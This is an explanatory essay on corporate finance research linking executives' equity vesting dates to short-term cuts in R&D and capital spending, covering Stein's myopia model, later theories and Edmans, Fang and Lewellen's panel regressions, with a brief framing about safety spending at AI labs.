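# Equity Vesting Dates and Cuts in Long-Term Investment: The Corporate Finance Evidence and Its Bearing on Safety Spending at AI Labs

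## How equity pay vests and why the date might matter

Equity vests when shares or share options that a company has granted to an employee become the employee's own. Companies use vesting mainly to keep people, since anyone who leaves early gives up whatever has not yet vested. Listed companies pay their chief executives largely in equity, and many technology companies, including developers of advanced AI, also pay ordinary staff partly in equity.

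Corporate finance researchers study vesting dates because a person who is about to sell shares has a reason to care about this quarter's share price. A chief executive can influence that price, for instance by postponing research that costs money today and pays off years from now. Economists call it myopia when a company gives up investment worth more than it costs in order to raise current earnings or the current share price. Safety spending at an AI lab (the money, computing power and staff time it devotes to making its systems safe and secure) looks exposed to the same pressure, because the lab spends now and much of the benefit comes late. No study found so far measures the effect of vesting on safety spending at an AI lab, so any conclusion about the labs is an inference from other companies.

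### From award to sale

Suppose the board of a listed American company awards its chief executive 40,000 restricted stock units (RSUs) on 17 March 2025, when the shares trade at $50. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Equity (Stock)-Based Compensation Audit Technique Guide* (2024) describes RSUs as unsecured and unfunded promises to pay cash or stock in the future. So on the award date she gets no new shares or votes, and she usually owes no tax on the award.

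A quarter of the grant vests on each anniversary if she stays in the job. The first 10,000 units vest on 17 March 2026, when the shares trade at $60. She therefore has income of $600,000, which the tax authority treats much like a cash bonus. If the tax rate is 37 percent, the company can withhold 3,700 shares to cover the tax and put the other 6,300 in her account. The shares may arrive a little after the units vest. According to Carta's *Restricted stock units (RSU)*, a company might deliver on a single day all the units that vested during a quarter. Speakers at a payroll conference, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Security, RSUs Among Benefits With Compliance Risks*, tied the income tax to delivery, not to vesting. For most holders the two dates are days or weeks apart.

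She still cannot sell. Companies commonly bar insiders from trading late in a quarter, when those insiders know roughly how the results will look, and let them trade again once the results are out. Her company's ban began on 15 March. The company publishes its first-quarter results on 30 April and lets insiders trade again from 4 May, about seven weeks after her shares vested. She sells 5,000 shares on 18 May, in the quarter after they vested, and keeps 1,300.

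She could have shortened the gap by setting up a trading plan in advance. Under *Rule 10b5-1* of the SEC, the US markets regulator, a person has a defence against a charge of insider trading if she trades under a written plan that she adopted when she had no inside information. The required wait between adopting a plan and the first trade under it is 90 to 120 days for directors and officers, and 30 days for other staff. Because she had known her vesting date since the award, she could have adopted a plan in early November and had a broker sell the shares on the day they arrived.

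In other cases, the gap between vesting and being able to sell is much longer. When a company lists on a stock exchange, its existing holders usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a period after the listing, which sometimes lifts in stages. The model prospectus wording in Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale* makes staff shares eligible for public sale subject to vesting, any lock-up and further limits on people close to the company. Holders of private-company shares generally have to wait for a listing, a takeover or a tender offer, which is an organised sale in which staff may sell some shares at a set price. Some private companies delay vesting itself by attaching a listing condition to their RSUs, so that the units vest only if the company also goes public, however long the holder has served.

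### Options, schedules and conditions

An option is a right to buy a share at a strike price fixed when the option is granted. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, point out that options strictly become exercisable rather than vest, but they follow common usage and say "vest" for options too. Exercise adds another date to the sequence. The holder may exercise as soon as the option vests or, as Morgan Stanley's *Stock Options 101* notes, wait until later in the option's term. She may then keep the shares or sell them.

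Suppose the board had given our chief executive 40,000 options with a strike price of $50. If the share price is $60 when the first 10,000 vest, she can pay $500,000 for shares worth $600,000, a gain of $100,000. At a share price of $45 she would have no reason to exercise, while 10,000 RSUs would still be worth $450,000 before tax. An option's value also changes by less than $1 when the share price changes by $1, so researchers convert options into share equivalents before adding them to stock.

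Options are also taxed differently. According to the IRS, the kind that executives generally receive produces taxable income at exercise, not at vesting. US law also allows incentive stock options, whose holders pay only capital gains tax if they keep the shares for at least two years after the grant and one year after exercise, which gives them a tax reason not to sell sooner.

A grant's schedule sets how much vests and when. Most grants to executives take three to five years to vest in full. Pay specialists use the word "cliff" in two ways. In technology companies, a cliff is an initial period, often a year, during which nothing vests and after which the accumulated part vests at once. Formation's *What is a Restricted Stock Unit or RSU?* gives four years with a one-year cliff as a typical schedule for staff. In executive pay, "cliff vesting" usually means that the whole grant vests on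 one day, while under "graded vesting" it vests in parts.

| Schedule | March 2026 | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Graded, once a year | 10,000 | 10,000 each March until 2029 |
| One-year cliff, then quarterly | 10,000 | 2,500 a quarter until March 2029 |
| Whole grant on one day, after four years | 0 | 40,000 in March 2029 |

Most companies also give refresh grants, which are further equity grants to existing employees, each with its own vesting schedule. If an employee on the quarterly schedule also receives 16,000 units every March from 2026, vesting quarterly over four years with no new cliff, then by the last year of her original grant she has three refresh grants vesting alongside it. Her quarterly total is then 5,500 units instead of 2,500. Overlapping grants make vesting more even, and the cliff is often the only date on which an unusually large amount vests. Executives whose grants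 vest once a year have large amounts vest at once, and because boards tend to make grants in the same month every year, these amounts fall in the same quarter.

The discussion so far has assumed time-based vesting, which requires only that the holder remain employed. Boards can also make vesting depend on performance, such as reaching a profit target or a certain share price. A time-based vesting date is fixed years ahead, and the chief executive can't move it by changing this quarter's budget. Under a profit target, however, a cut in research spending could raise profit and so cause the vesting. A researcher who saw both in the same quarter and concluded that the vesting led to the cut would have cause and effect reversed.

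### Why people sell when equity vests, and why they keep some

The usual reason for selling vested shares is to diversify. An executive's salary, bonus, reputation and unvested equity already depend on one company, and holding more of its shares adds to a risk she is not paid extra to bear. NerdWallet's *Restricted Stock Units (RSUs)* compares the shares to a cash bonus. Tax is due on their value whether or not the holder sells, so keeping them is like spending a cash bonus on the employer's stock. Some holders also sell shares to pay the tax.

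Edmans and colleagues argue that the vesting date can matter even for someone who already owns plenty of vested shares, because such a person often has a reason to keep a minimum stake, and newly vested shares count toward it. Many companies have ownership guidelines that require an executive to hold equity worth some multiple of salary or some percentage of the company, and usually only vested equity counts. Suppose our chief executive earns $800,000 and must hold five times that, or $4 million. Before March 2026 she has 70,000 vested shares, worth $4.2 million at $60 each, so she can sell only $200,000 worth. The 6,300 new shares raise that to $578,000. The same argument applies to a founder who wants to keep her votes above a certain level, since unvested equity carries no votes, and to an executive who holds a certain number of shares to show confidence in the company.

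Executives may also have reasons to keep some of their vested shares. They may expect the price to rise, and a complete exit would attract attention because senior officers of US companies have to report their sales publicly. The research depends only on sales being larger, on average, around the dates when more equity vests, even if executives keep most of their vested shares.

### Why research is a tempting thing to cut

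Accounting rules explain much of the attraction of cutting research and development (R&D). Under US rules dating from 1974, companies record R&D costs as an expense when they incur them, according to KPMG's *Research and development* (2025). The standard-setters judged the benefits of any single project too uncertain to count as an asset. Salaries make up a large part of R&D costs, and a researcher's pay this quarter reduces this quarter's profit by the full amount, even if the work leads to a product in 2032.

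So if our chief executive puts off $10 million of research in January 2026, her company's pre-tax profit for the first quarter is $10 million higher than it would have been. Investors see the higher figure on 30 April, four days before she may sell. The company has lost a product, or the chance of one, some years away, but its accounts don't record that loss. Edmans and colleagues argue that even forward-looking investors find it hard to value such distant cash flows straight away.

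Cutting capital expenditure, meaning spending on buildings and equipment, raises quarterly profit much less than cutting research. A company that buys $10 million of machines records an asset and spreads the cost over the machines' life as depreciation. With a five-year life, cancelling the purchase saves $500,000 of depreciation a quarter. If the company would have borrowed the money at 5 percent, it also saves $125,000 in interest. Quarterly profit rises by $625,000, about a sixteenth of the effect of the same cut in research. Cancelling the purchase also leaves the company with more cash or less debt, which investors may like for its own sake.

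The distinction between the two kinds of spending is less clear than this. Research equipment that a company could also use for something else counts as an asset, and its depreciation goes into R&D expense each year. Certain software development costs fall outside the US research rule. Companies outside the United States mostly report under international standards. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets* treats research as an expense but development spending that meets certain criteria as an asset, so a manager at such a company gains less current profit by cutting late-stage development. At AI companies, the expensed costs include much more than salaries. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported almost $9 billion of computing and infrastructure spending among Anthropic's expenses for the first half of 2026, though that figure does not separate research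 from serving customers.

### What the studies ask

The studies test whether a chief executive who expects to sell shares soon invests less than she otherwise would. That requires a measure of how much she stands to gain or lose from the near-term share price, and the two obvious measures both fail.

An executive who holds *α* shares at a price *P* owns stock worth *αP*. If she plans to sell a fraction *ω* of it soon, the amount that depends on the near-term price is *ωαP*. After the March delivery our chief executive owns 76,300 shares, worth about $4.6 million, but if she plans to sell 5,000 of them in May, only $300,000 depends on the price in May. Her other shares gain from the company's long-run success, and if anything discourage her from harming it. Two executives with identical holdings can therefore have very different reasons to care about this quarter's share price.

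The other possible measure is how much stock she actually sells. But she chooses to sell, and her reasons may also affect investment. An executive who learns privately that the company's prospects have worsened may sell shares and cut research for that reason, even if the sale had no influence on the cut. Some sales are also unexpected, such as one to pay for a divorce. A sale she did not foresee when she set the budget in January cannot have affected that budget, so counting it adds noise to the measure.

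*Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, a summary by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen of an early draft of their paper, describes the ideal experiment as one in which an outside force compels the chief executive to sell shares and she knows about it well ahead. Nobody can run that experiment on real companies, but time-based vesting comes fairly close because the board set the dates years earlier and the executive has known them ever since. Much of this research therefore relies on vesting equity, the dollar value of a chief executive's stock and options due to vest in a given quarter. This is a good proxy for the sales she expects to make only if she can sell the shares soon after they vest. The wait is usually a few weeks at a listed company, but at a private one an employee's shares may vest years before anyone is allowed to buy them.

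## Theory: when a manager gains by cutting a good investment

Putting off research before a sale helps a chief executive only if buyers then pay more for her shares, and they may not. Since 2006 American companies have had to disclose their top executives' equity grants one by one, so investors can work out roughly when a large block vests. They could discount any good results that arrive just beforehand. The economist Michael Jensen argued along these lines in 1986. If managers cannot systematically fool investors, a manager who cares about the share price should look after the company's long-run value, and myopia should be a problem mainly where managers own too little stock.

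In Stein's (1989) model, from *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, managers inflate earnings even though investors correctly judge by how much.

### Stein's model, step by step

In Stein's model, a company's natural earnings are what it would earn in a year if its manager did nothing to inflate the figures. Natural earnings have a lasting part, which drifts up or down at random, and a temporary part, which is gone the next year. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so investors treat each year's earnings as a clue to the lasting part. When earnings are $1 higher than expected, investors raise their forecast for every later year by a fraction *a* of that dollar.

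Stein derives *a* from the relative variances of the two kinds of shock. If the lasting shocks have a twentieth of the variance of the temporary ones, *a* is 0.2. If the variances are equal, *a* is about 0.6. An extra *a* dollars a year is worth *a/r* today at a discount rate of *r*, so with *a* at 0.2 and *r* at 10 percent, one extra dollar of earnings adds $2 to the company's market value.

The manager can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, which she does by skipping projects or selling assets before they have paid off. If she borrows an amount *x*, this year's earnings rise by *x* and next year's fall by a larger amount, *c(x)*. The first projects she skips would have earned just 10 percent, so giving them up costs the company almost nothing on balance. After that she has to skip better and better projects, so each further dollar she borrows costs more. Stein also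 assumes that investors cannot see *x*.

The company pays out its earnings as a dividend. The manager then sells a fraction *ω* of her shares at the market price and keeps the rest. Stein leaves the reason for the sale open and suggests several, including a takeover bid that forces her to sell. Equity that vests is a further reason. She borrows up to the point where

*c′(x)* = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − *ω*)] × [1 + *ωa/r*]

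Here *c′(x)* is what the last dollar she borrows costs the company next year. Subtracting one gives her hurdle rate, the return a project must promise before she will fund it. If she sells nothing, the hurdle rate is *r*, which is the right one for shareholders. Stein gives no numerical example, but his formula with *r* at 10 percent produces these hurdle rates:

| Share of her stock she sells each year | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.6 |
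|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 percent | 11% | 13% | 18% |
| 5 percent | 16% | 27% | 51% |
| 10 percent | 22% | 47% | 96% |

The values in the lower rows look too large to describe real companies. In the model, nobody can stop the manager, and investors see none of what she gives up. The pattern is more useful than the size of the values. The manager requires a higher return from new projects as she sells more shares and as investors read more into current earnings.

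### Why she carries on when investors expect it

Suppose a manager postpones $10 million of research every year, and each postponement costs the company $13 million the year after. Reported earnings are then $3 million a year below natural earnings. Investors know this, add the $3 million back, and value the company correctly.

If she stops postponing research one year, earnings come in $10 million below what investors expected. They cannot see that she has funded the research, so they conclude that the business has probably weakened. With *a* at 0.2, the company's market value falls by $20 million just as she is about to sell. If investors instead assumed she never postponed anything, she could postpone $10 million of research and add $20 million to the market value, and their trust would soon prove mistaken. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better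 off if she made no cuts and investors suspected none, but that outcome does not hold, so the company keeps losing good projects even though no one is deceived.

Jensen had cited two facts against myopia, and Stein answered both. One was that share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, which suggests a manager could raise the price by investing. Stein replied that a myopic manager announces only projects that clear her inflated hurdle rate. Those projects are unusually good, so announcing them should please investors even if she has quietly dropped many others.

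The other fact was that young companies such as the biotechnology firm Genentech had high share prices while losing money and investing heavily. Stein argued that *a* is close to zero for such a company, because investors can learn little from today's loss about a product that does not exist yet. Pressure should be stronger at a mature company, where this year's profit is a good guide to next year's. A money manager told him that analysts of high-tech start-ups joked about ignoring current earnings until they turned positive.

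Stein also gave the example of Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker. In 1980 it set up a subsidiary to finance small technology firms, and by the end of 1984 it had put more than $28 million into over a dozen of them. The small firms' losses did not appear in Analog's income statement until an accounting change in 1985. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's own R&D kept growing briskly. The drop could have happened without any change in the economics of the small firms. Stein said a broader study was needed to find out whether Analog's experience was typical.

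### How much she must be selling

The arithmetic behind Stein's formula is easier to see in a simpler case. Edmans and colleagues write a chief executive's wealth, in the form that models of myopia typically use, as her salary plus the value of her shares, with each future share price weighted by the fraction of her shares she will sell at that price:

*W* = *S* + *α*[*ω₀P₀* + *ω₁P₁* + *ω₂P₂* + …]

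The fractions add up to one, and the later prices are the ones she expects. Now suppose there are only two dates, "now" and "later". A research cut raises the price now by *b* and lowers the later price by *v*. She gains *b* on every share she sells now and loses *v* on every share she keeps, so she benefits from the cut when

*ωb* > (1 − *ω*)*v*

Suppose cutting the research raises the price of the shares she sells now by *b* = $6 each and lowers the value of the shares she keeps by *v* = $4 each. If she sells 40 of every 100 shares now, she gains $240 on those and loses $240 on the other 60, so the threshold is *ω* = 0.4. If she sells a smaller fraction, she is better off funding the research.

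Stein's manager follows the same rule. In the middle column of the table, she sells a tenth of her shares and stops cutting when, for the last dollar postponed, the shares she sells gain $3 ($1 of dividend and $2 of price) and the shares she keeps lose 33 cents. The gain is nine times the loss, matching the nine shares she keeps for each one she sells.

The chief executive in the earlier example has about 106,000 shares, counting her 30,000 unvested units, and plans to sell 5,000 in May. She would gain from a cut only if the price rise were more than about 20 times the lasting loss. The chief executives whom Edmans and colleagues studied had, on average, $785,000 of equity vesting in a quarter and $5,656,000 still unvested. An executive with those holdings who sold everything that vested and owned no other equity would gain only if *b* exceeded 7.2 times *v*. Any vested shares the executive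 kept would raise that figure.

That average includes the 62 percent of quarters in which nothing vested. In the other quarters, the equity that vested was worth about $2.1 million on average. With the same unvested holdings, the ratio in those quarters would be nearer 2.7.

Edmans and colleagues conclude that unvested equity limits how much value a rational chief executive will destroy, and they add that the board might block a large cut. Executives are most likely to cut projects that are barely worth doing, because *v* is close to zero for those projects. So theory suggests that vesting should lead executives to cut marginal projects and keep the best ones. But the cuts need not be small. If investors read a great deal into one quarter's earnings, *b* is large, and a manager who sells a modest fraction may still give up some good projects.

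### When investors can see the spending

The argument so far depends on investors being unable to tell how much the manager is investing. Stein's examples were spending that gets lost among running costs, such as extra staff to look after clients, or low prices that win customers who will stay. He thought managers least likely to sacrifice plant and equipment, because outsiders can easily see that spending. R&D falls in between, because companies report it separately from other expenses, so investors can notice a cut but can tell little from the total about which projects were cut.

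Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects*, showed that the result can reverse depending on what investors observe. When investors cannot observe the level of long-term investment, managers who care about the near-term price invest too little, as in Stein's model. When investors can observe the level but not how productive the investment is, these managers invest too much. Investors then take a large research budget as a sign that the company has good ideas and a cut as a sign that it has run out of them, so a chief executive about to sell shares would have a reason to announce a new laboratory.

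Edmans and colleagues doubt that this second effect dominates for R&D. They cite evidence that investors undervalue research spending, in which case cutting it could raise the price. They also point out that if cuts did send a bad signal, a fall in R&D before vesting dates would be harder to find. A study that finds such a fall has therefore done so despite any Bebchuk–Stole effect.

A manager's incentive to cut also depends on how far ahead investors' information reaches. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023), in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, assume that managers underinvest because the share price only partly reflects the value of their projects. Underinvestment is worse when investors are well informed about the next year or two but the project pays off in ten. They found that companies with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term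 information improved. In the threshold, better long-term information lowers *b*, because the share price already reflects some of the loss on the day of the cut.

### When long vesting makes things worse

The threshold rule seems to favor making equity vest later, since a manager who sells a smaller fraction now has less to gain from a cut. But Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, found a flaw in this remedy, which is that a chief executive who loses her job usually loses her unvested equity too. He cites a study of 179 departures in which executives generally forfeited unvested equity unless they had reached a minimum retirement age.

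In his model, a newly hired chief executive divides a fixed budget between a short-term project and a more productive long-term one. Nobody yet knows whether she suits the job, so the board looks at the early results and replaces her if they are bad. If all her options vest at the end, she earns something only if the early results are good enough to save her job and the later results are also good. She therefore maximises the chance of both, which requires putting a good part of the budget into the short-term project. How much more the long-term project would pay doesn't affect her choice.

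Suppose half of new chief executives suit the job, and for those who do, each project has a 20 percent chance of success with no money and 60 percent with the whole budget. Early success is worth $100 million to the company, later success is worth $110 million, and replacing a chief executive costs $1 million. Under Laux's formulas, shareholders would want about 70 percent of the budget in the long-term project and the rest in the short-term one, because early results help the board find out whether it hired the right person. A chief executive whose options all vest at the end puts 50 percent in the long-term project.

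Laux's solution is to let some of the chief executive's options vest early but forbid her to exercise them until the long-term results are known. She then keeps those options if the board dismisses her, so she has less need to impress it, and their value still depends on the long run. Cash severance would also reduce her need to impress the board, but its value wouldn't depend on long-term results. Early vesting also rewards a chief executive who makes no effort, so the best contract in the model still leads to somewhat too much investment in the short-term project.

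The danger Stein described therefore comes from the date when the manager can sell her equity, while the danger Laux described comes from the date when she becomes its owner. Laux warns that a law imposing minimum vesting periods could make myopia worse. His argument is strongest for a new chief executive hired from outside. He accepts the usual view that long vesting protects long-term investment when the chief executive is well established and unlikely to lose her job.

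### Vesting over a whole career

*Dynamic CEO Compensation*, by Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, considers how a board should design a chief executive's pay if it could do so for her whole career and afterward. The paper proposes an account that holds her expected future pay in company stock and cash, under two rules.

One rule keeps the proportion of stock in the account high enough to make effort worthwhile. In their example, a chief executive with $10 million in total values a week's holiday at 6 percent of that, and working through it would raise the company's value by 10 percent, so she needs $6 million in stock to give up the holiday. If the share price halves, she has $3 million of stock and $4 million of cash. The account then uses $1.2 million of the cash to buy more stock, which brings the proportion back to 60 percent without the board compensating her for the fall.

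The other rule lets her withdraw only a percentage of the account each year. When the price rises, the account can sell some stock to reduce her risk, but the money stays in the account in case the price later falls back. With ordinary restricted stock she can sell only when the stock vests, so a board that wants to reduce her risk must also let her take the money out.

To prevent myopia, the withdrawals must continue after she retires, and their value must still depend on how the company does. This exposure has to last as long as the slowest harm takes to appear, so if she can hide a cost for five years, it must last five years after she leaves. It also has to grow over time, because she cares less about a distant loss than about an immediate gain. The model allows for investments that pay off only in certain circumstances. The paper's example is spending on factory safety, which pays off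 if there is a disaster. A manager can skip that spending every year and see no ill effect in most of them.

Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, agree that boards should defer pay but think that eliminating myopia costs too much. If a chief executive's pay stays tied to the share price after she retires, the company has to pay her for bearing that risk but gets no extra work in return. The best contract in their model therefore tolerates some manipulation, meaning action that raises measured performance at the company's expense, so that the board can get more effort from her.

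Pay tied to a given year's performance encourages manipulation in that year but discourages it in earlier years, because the damage would reduce the later pay. A manager near retirement has few later years left, so future pay does less to deter manipulation. In one model, a larger part of the manager's incentives vests each year as she approaches retirement, and manipulation increases with it. Vesting also speeds up after good performance and slows down after bad, whereas without manipulation the dates could be fixed in advance.

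*The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation* (Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues, 2011) gives a further reason for short vesting. In its model, the best average vesting period becomes shorter as the company's shares become more mispriced, and the paper reports data that support this. If boards consider mispricing or similar factors when they set vesting periods, a simple comparison of companies with short and long vesting would also reflect differences in those factors.

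### Where the predictions differ

| Model | Expected behaviour | Where it should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Stein | Manager cuts investment before she sells | Spending that outsiders cannot see; mature companies |
| Bebchuk and Stole, visible spending | Manager raises investment before she sells | Projects whose cost is public but whose quality is not |
| Laux | Manager favours short-term projects while much of her equity is unvested | New chief executives whom the board may dismiss |
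| Marinovic and Varas | Manager manipulates more as retirement approaches | Final years in office |

The simplest test is whether investment rises or falls in the quarter when a large block of equity vests. A fall favours Stein over the visible-spending case in Bebchuk and Stole. In Stein's model, the fall should be larger for spending that outsiders cannot identify. Company accounts record such spending badly, so studies that rely on reported R&D and capital expenditure may miss part of the effect.

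Stein's model also implies that if investors expect inflated earnings before a sale, the share price should rise less on the same earnings when more of the chief executive's equity is vesting. In the early draft of their vesting paper, Edmans and colleagues found that, for given earnings, share prices rose less on the announcement at companies with more vesting equity. This is consistent with investors anticipating the inflation, but it does not by itself establish that the executives had cut anything.

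In Laux's model, a large holding of unvested equity can harm investment when the board may dismiss the chief executive, whereas in the threshold example it protects investment. To tell these effects apart, a study would have to compare new chief executives with established ones, because an average across both groups could hide opposite effects.

None of these comparisons shows whether a cut was a mistake. Jensen believed that managers left to themselves often spend too much, in which case pressure from the share price would remove waste. This view, called the efficiency hypothesis, also predicts that investment falls before a vesting date. Stein pointed out that higher profit margins after a cut would not prove this hypothesis, because a company that stops charging low prices to win customers also reports better margins for a while. Over a longer period, though, sales and profits should suffer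 if the cut removed good projects but not if it removed waste.

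## Panel studies of scheduled vesting and investment

To test Stein's prediction, Edmans and colleagues used a panel that tracked 2,043 American listed companies quarter by quarter. They compared a company's investment in quarters when much of its chief executive's equity vested with its investment in quarters when little or none did. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the paper in 2017. Earlier drafts measured vesting by the year, and their numbers still circulate. For example, an abstract in London Business School's repository includes a 0.25 percent fall in the growth of R&D relative to assets, which is based on the annual measure.

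### From pay disclosures to vesting equity

The researchers used Equilar's data for 2006 to 2010, which cover the equity grants that Russell 3000 companies disclose for their top executives. The data give annual totals, but companies report investment quarterly, so the researchers had to work out in which quarter each grant vested.

They illustrate the method with James McCann, chief executive of the flower seller 1-800-Flowers.com, in the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 2009. During the year, his unvested options at a strike price of $8.45 fell from 20,000 to 10,000, and those at $6.52 fell from 30,000 to 20,000, so 10,000 of each had vested. Options usually vest and expire on anniversaries of the grant. These were due to expire on 2 December 2014 and 13 October 2015, which puts both vesting dates in the quarter from October to December 2008. The 20,000 vested options counted as about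 16,300 shares, worth $98,400 at $6.02, the share price when the quarter began.

Stock has no expiry date, so estimating when it vested took more guesswork. McCann had 67,434 shares vest during the year. None came from the two stock grants whose dates Equilar had recorded, in October 2008 and May 2009, so they must have come from older grants. The researchers assumed that his board had made those grants in the same two quarters of the year, and they assigned half the vesting shares to each quarter.

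| Quarter | Options | Stock | Vesting equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2008 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| October–December 2008 | $98,400 | $202,976 | $301,376 |
| January–March 2009 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| April–June 2009 | $0 | $69,794 | $69,794 |

The same number of shares counted for much less in the spring because the price had fallen to $2.07.

The even split is a reasonable guess. Of the 1,758 companies in the sample that granted restricted stock more than once after 2006, 83 percent made repeat grants in the same month. Random errors in the dates would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. The results hold under other assumptions about stock, and they hold up well for options alone, whose dates are much more certain.

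Boards set most vesting dates years ahead, so the measure is unlikely to reflect current investment opportunities. A board that wrote a vesting schedule in 2005 could not have known whether the company would have good projects to fund in the spring of 2009.

The measure still depends on the current share price, since a higher price makes the same grant worth more. But a high price usually goes with good prospects and more investment, so this dependence should make investment rise with vesting equity, the opposite of what Stein's model predicts. The researchers also control for the price in several ways, and they get the same results when they count every option as 0.7 of a share, the sample average, whatever the current price.

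### The regression

The final sample has 26,724 firm-quarters from fiscal years 2007 to 2010, after the researchers dropped financial companies and utilities. Nothing vested in 62 percent of those quarters. Options made up roughly three-quarters of the vesting equity. For each quarter the researchers estimate

Δ*INV* = *α* + *β* × *VESTING* + *γ* × *CONTROLS* + fixed effects + error

Δ*INV* is the change in investment from the previous quarter, divided by the company's total assets. *VESTING* is the chief executive's equity that vests in the quarter. It covers the same quarter as the change in investment because she knows the amount when the quarter starts and can adjust her budget to it. If vesting leads to cuts, *β* is negative.

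The fixed effects remove each company's average, each year's average and the average for each of the four quarters. A company's consistently fast investment growth therefore doesn't count as evidence, and neither does a general slump such as that of 2009. The controls include the company's market value relative to its assets, recent share returns, cash and debt, which should capture how many good projects it has and whether it can pay for them. They also include the executive's age, time in the job, salary, bonus and other equity.

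The researchers ran the regression for five measures of investment: R&D, capital expenditure, net capital expenditure (the growth in plant and equipment on the balance sheet after depreciation), and the sum of R&D and each kind of capital expenditure. All five estimates of *β* were negative. Four were statistically significant at the 1 percent level and the fifth at the 5 percent level.

For R&D plus net capital expenditure, the estimate is −0.224, with vesting equity in billions of dollars. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity, $2.3 million, corresponds to a fall in investment of 0.052 percent of assets in the quarter, or about 0.2 percent at an annual rate. The researchers put this at 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets. For the median company in the sample, which had assets of $856 million, the fall is about $445,000 in the quarter, or $1.8 million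 a year. The figures for the other measures are smaller.

| Investment measure | Estimate of *β* | Annualised fall, share of assets | At the median company |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | −0.060 | 0.06% | $0.5 million |
| Capital expenditure | −0.089 | 0.08% | $0.7 million |
| Net capital expenditure | −0.149 | 0.14% | $1.2 million |
| R&D plus capital expenditure | −0.159 | 0.15% | $1.3 million |
| R&D plus net capital expenditure | −0.224 | 0.21% | $1.8 million |

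R&D accounts for only about a quarter of the largest figure, which is surprising because cutting research spending raises quarterly profit much more than cutting spending on machinery. Part of the reason may be that many companies report no R&D. The researchers counted these companies' R&D spending as zero, and the companies had only capital expenditure to cut.

The effect is also small compared with the usual variation in investment. The standard deviation of the quarterly change in investment was 2.9 percent of assets, more than 50 times the effect of vesting. All the variables in the regression together explain about 6 percent of the variation. Nobody could detect an effect this small in one company's accounts around a vesting date.

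The theory predicts a small effect, because most chief executives in the sample owned far more equity than was about to vest. The median executive had $13.3 million of vested equity and $1.8 million unvested. If she sold the $2.1 million that vested in an average vesting quarter and kept the rest, she would gain from cutting investment only if the immediate rise in the share price were about seven times the lasting loss. McCann owned about $236 million of vested equity, so almost no cut could have left him better off.

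The amount of unvested equity had no measurable relation to investment, but the estimate averages over new and established chief executives, so it doesn't test Laux's model.

### How sturdy the result is

To guard against reverse causality from profit targets, the researchers recalculated vesting equity using only grants that vest with time, and all five estimates remained negative and statistically significant. They also separated stock from options, because only 1.9 percent of options in the Equilar data had performance conditions, compared with 35 percent of stock. The estimates for options were significant for four of the five measures. The results changed little when the researchers dropped all the controls, or when they compared each chief executive with herself over time instead of each company with itself.

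The result weakens when the researchers use the level of investment instead of its change. All five estimates are still negative, but only one is significant at 5 percent and another at 10 percent. The researchers suggest that a company can easily slow its growth by hiring fewer researchers or starting fewer programs, while reducing the level means laying people off or closing projects halfway through. That is plausible, but slower growth for a quarter also leaves investment lower than it would have been, so the effect should appear to some extent in both measures. The level may vary too much for other reasons to show the effect clearly.

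### From vesting to selling

In theory, vesting affects investment because executives expect to sell the shares that vest. The researchers test this link with an instrumental-variable method, which uses vesting equity to predict executives' equity sales and then relates the predicted sales to investment. When vesting equity rose by one standard deviation, sales in the same quarter rose by $140,000, which is 16 percent of average sales and about six cents for each extra dollar that vested. The true response is probably larger, since many executives have to wait for the next quarter's trading window to sell and the estimate excludes those sales.

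Higher predicted sales were associated with lower investment growth on all five measures. For R&D plus net capital expenditure, the estimate was −3.8, which is roughly the original −0.224 divided by the 0.059 dollars of sales per extra dollar of vesting. The method therefore converts the first result into an effect per dollar sold but does not independently confirm it. The conversion is valid only if vesting affects investment solely through sales. Vesting could also affect investment in other ways, for example by making chief executives more likely to leave, since a change of leadership can disrupt investment. The researchers included an indicator for new chief executives partly for this reason.

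When they used actual sales instead of predicted ones, the relation with investment was close to zero. They attributed this to unforeseen sales, but it could also mean that selling matters less than the theory claims. The paper's findings on earnings guidance and analysts' forecasts offer separate evidence about whether executives prepare the market for a sale.

### Did boards expect investment to fall?

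Under the timing hypothesis, boards schedule equity to vest when they expect investment opportunities to decline, so vesting and lower investment coincide but neither causes the other. Edmans and colleagues cite evidence that companies with more R&D pay their executives over longer periods, which suggests that boards consider investment when they design pay. But the hypothesis could explain the main result only if boards forecast a dip in investment opportunities in a particular quarter several years ahead.

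The researchers therefore kept only grants that were at least two years old. They also discarded every grant from before 2006, because Equilar doesn't give their dates, even though many of those were older still. All five estimates remained negative with much less data. Two were significant at the 1 percent level, two at 5 percent and one at 10 percent.

This makes deliberate forecasting an unlikely explanation. A seasonal pattern is harder to rule out because it would require no forecast. A company's equity tends to vest in the same quarter every year, and investment is seasonal too. The regression controls for seasonal patterns that all companies share. But if retailers, for example, tend to make grants in the quarter when they build the fewest shops, while manufacturers tend to make them in their own slow quarter, those lulls would appear in the regression as an effect of vesting. Limiting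 the sample to older grants would not help, since a grant from three years ago vests in the same season as one from last year. Seasonality could explain at most part of the result, though, because some of the variation in vesting equity is between years rather than between seasons.

### Was the lost investment worth having?

The researchers tested the efficiency hypothesis on the reasoning that an executive who was cutting waste would also do so in other ways. They found no relation between vesting equity and changes in sales growth, or in the cost of goods sold or operating expenses relative to sales.

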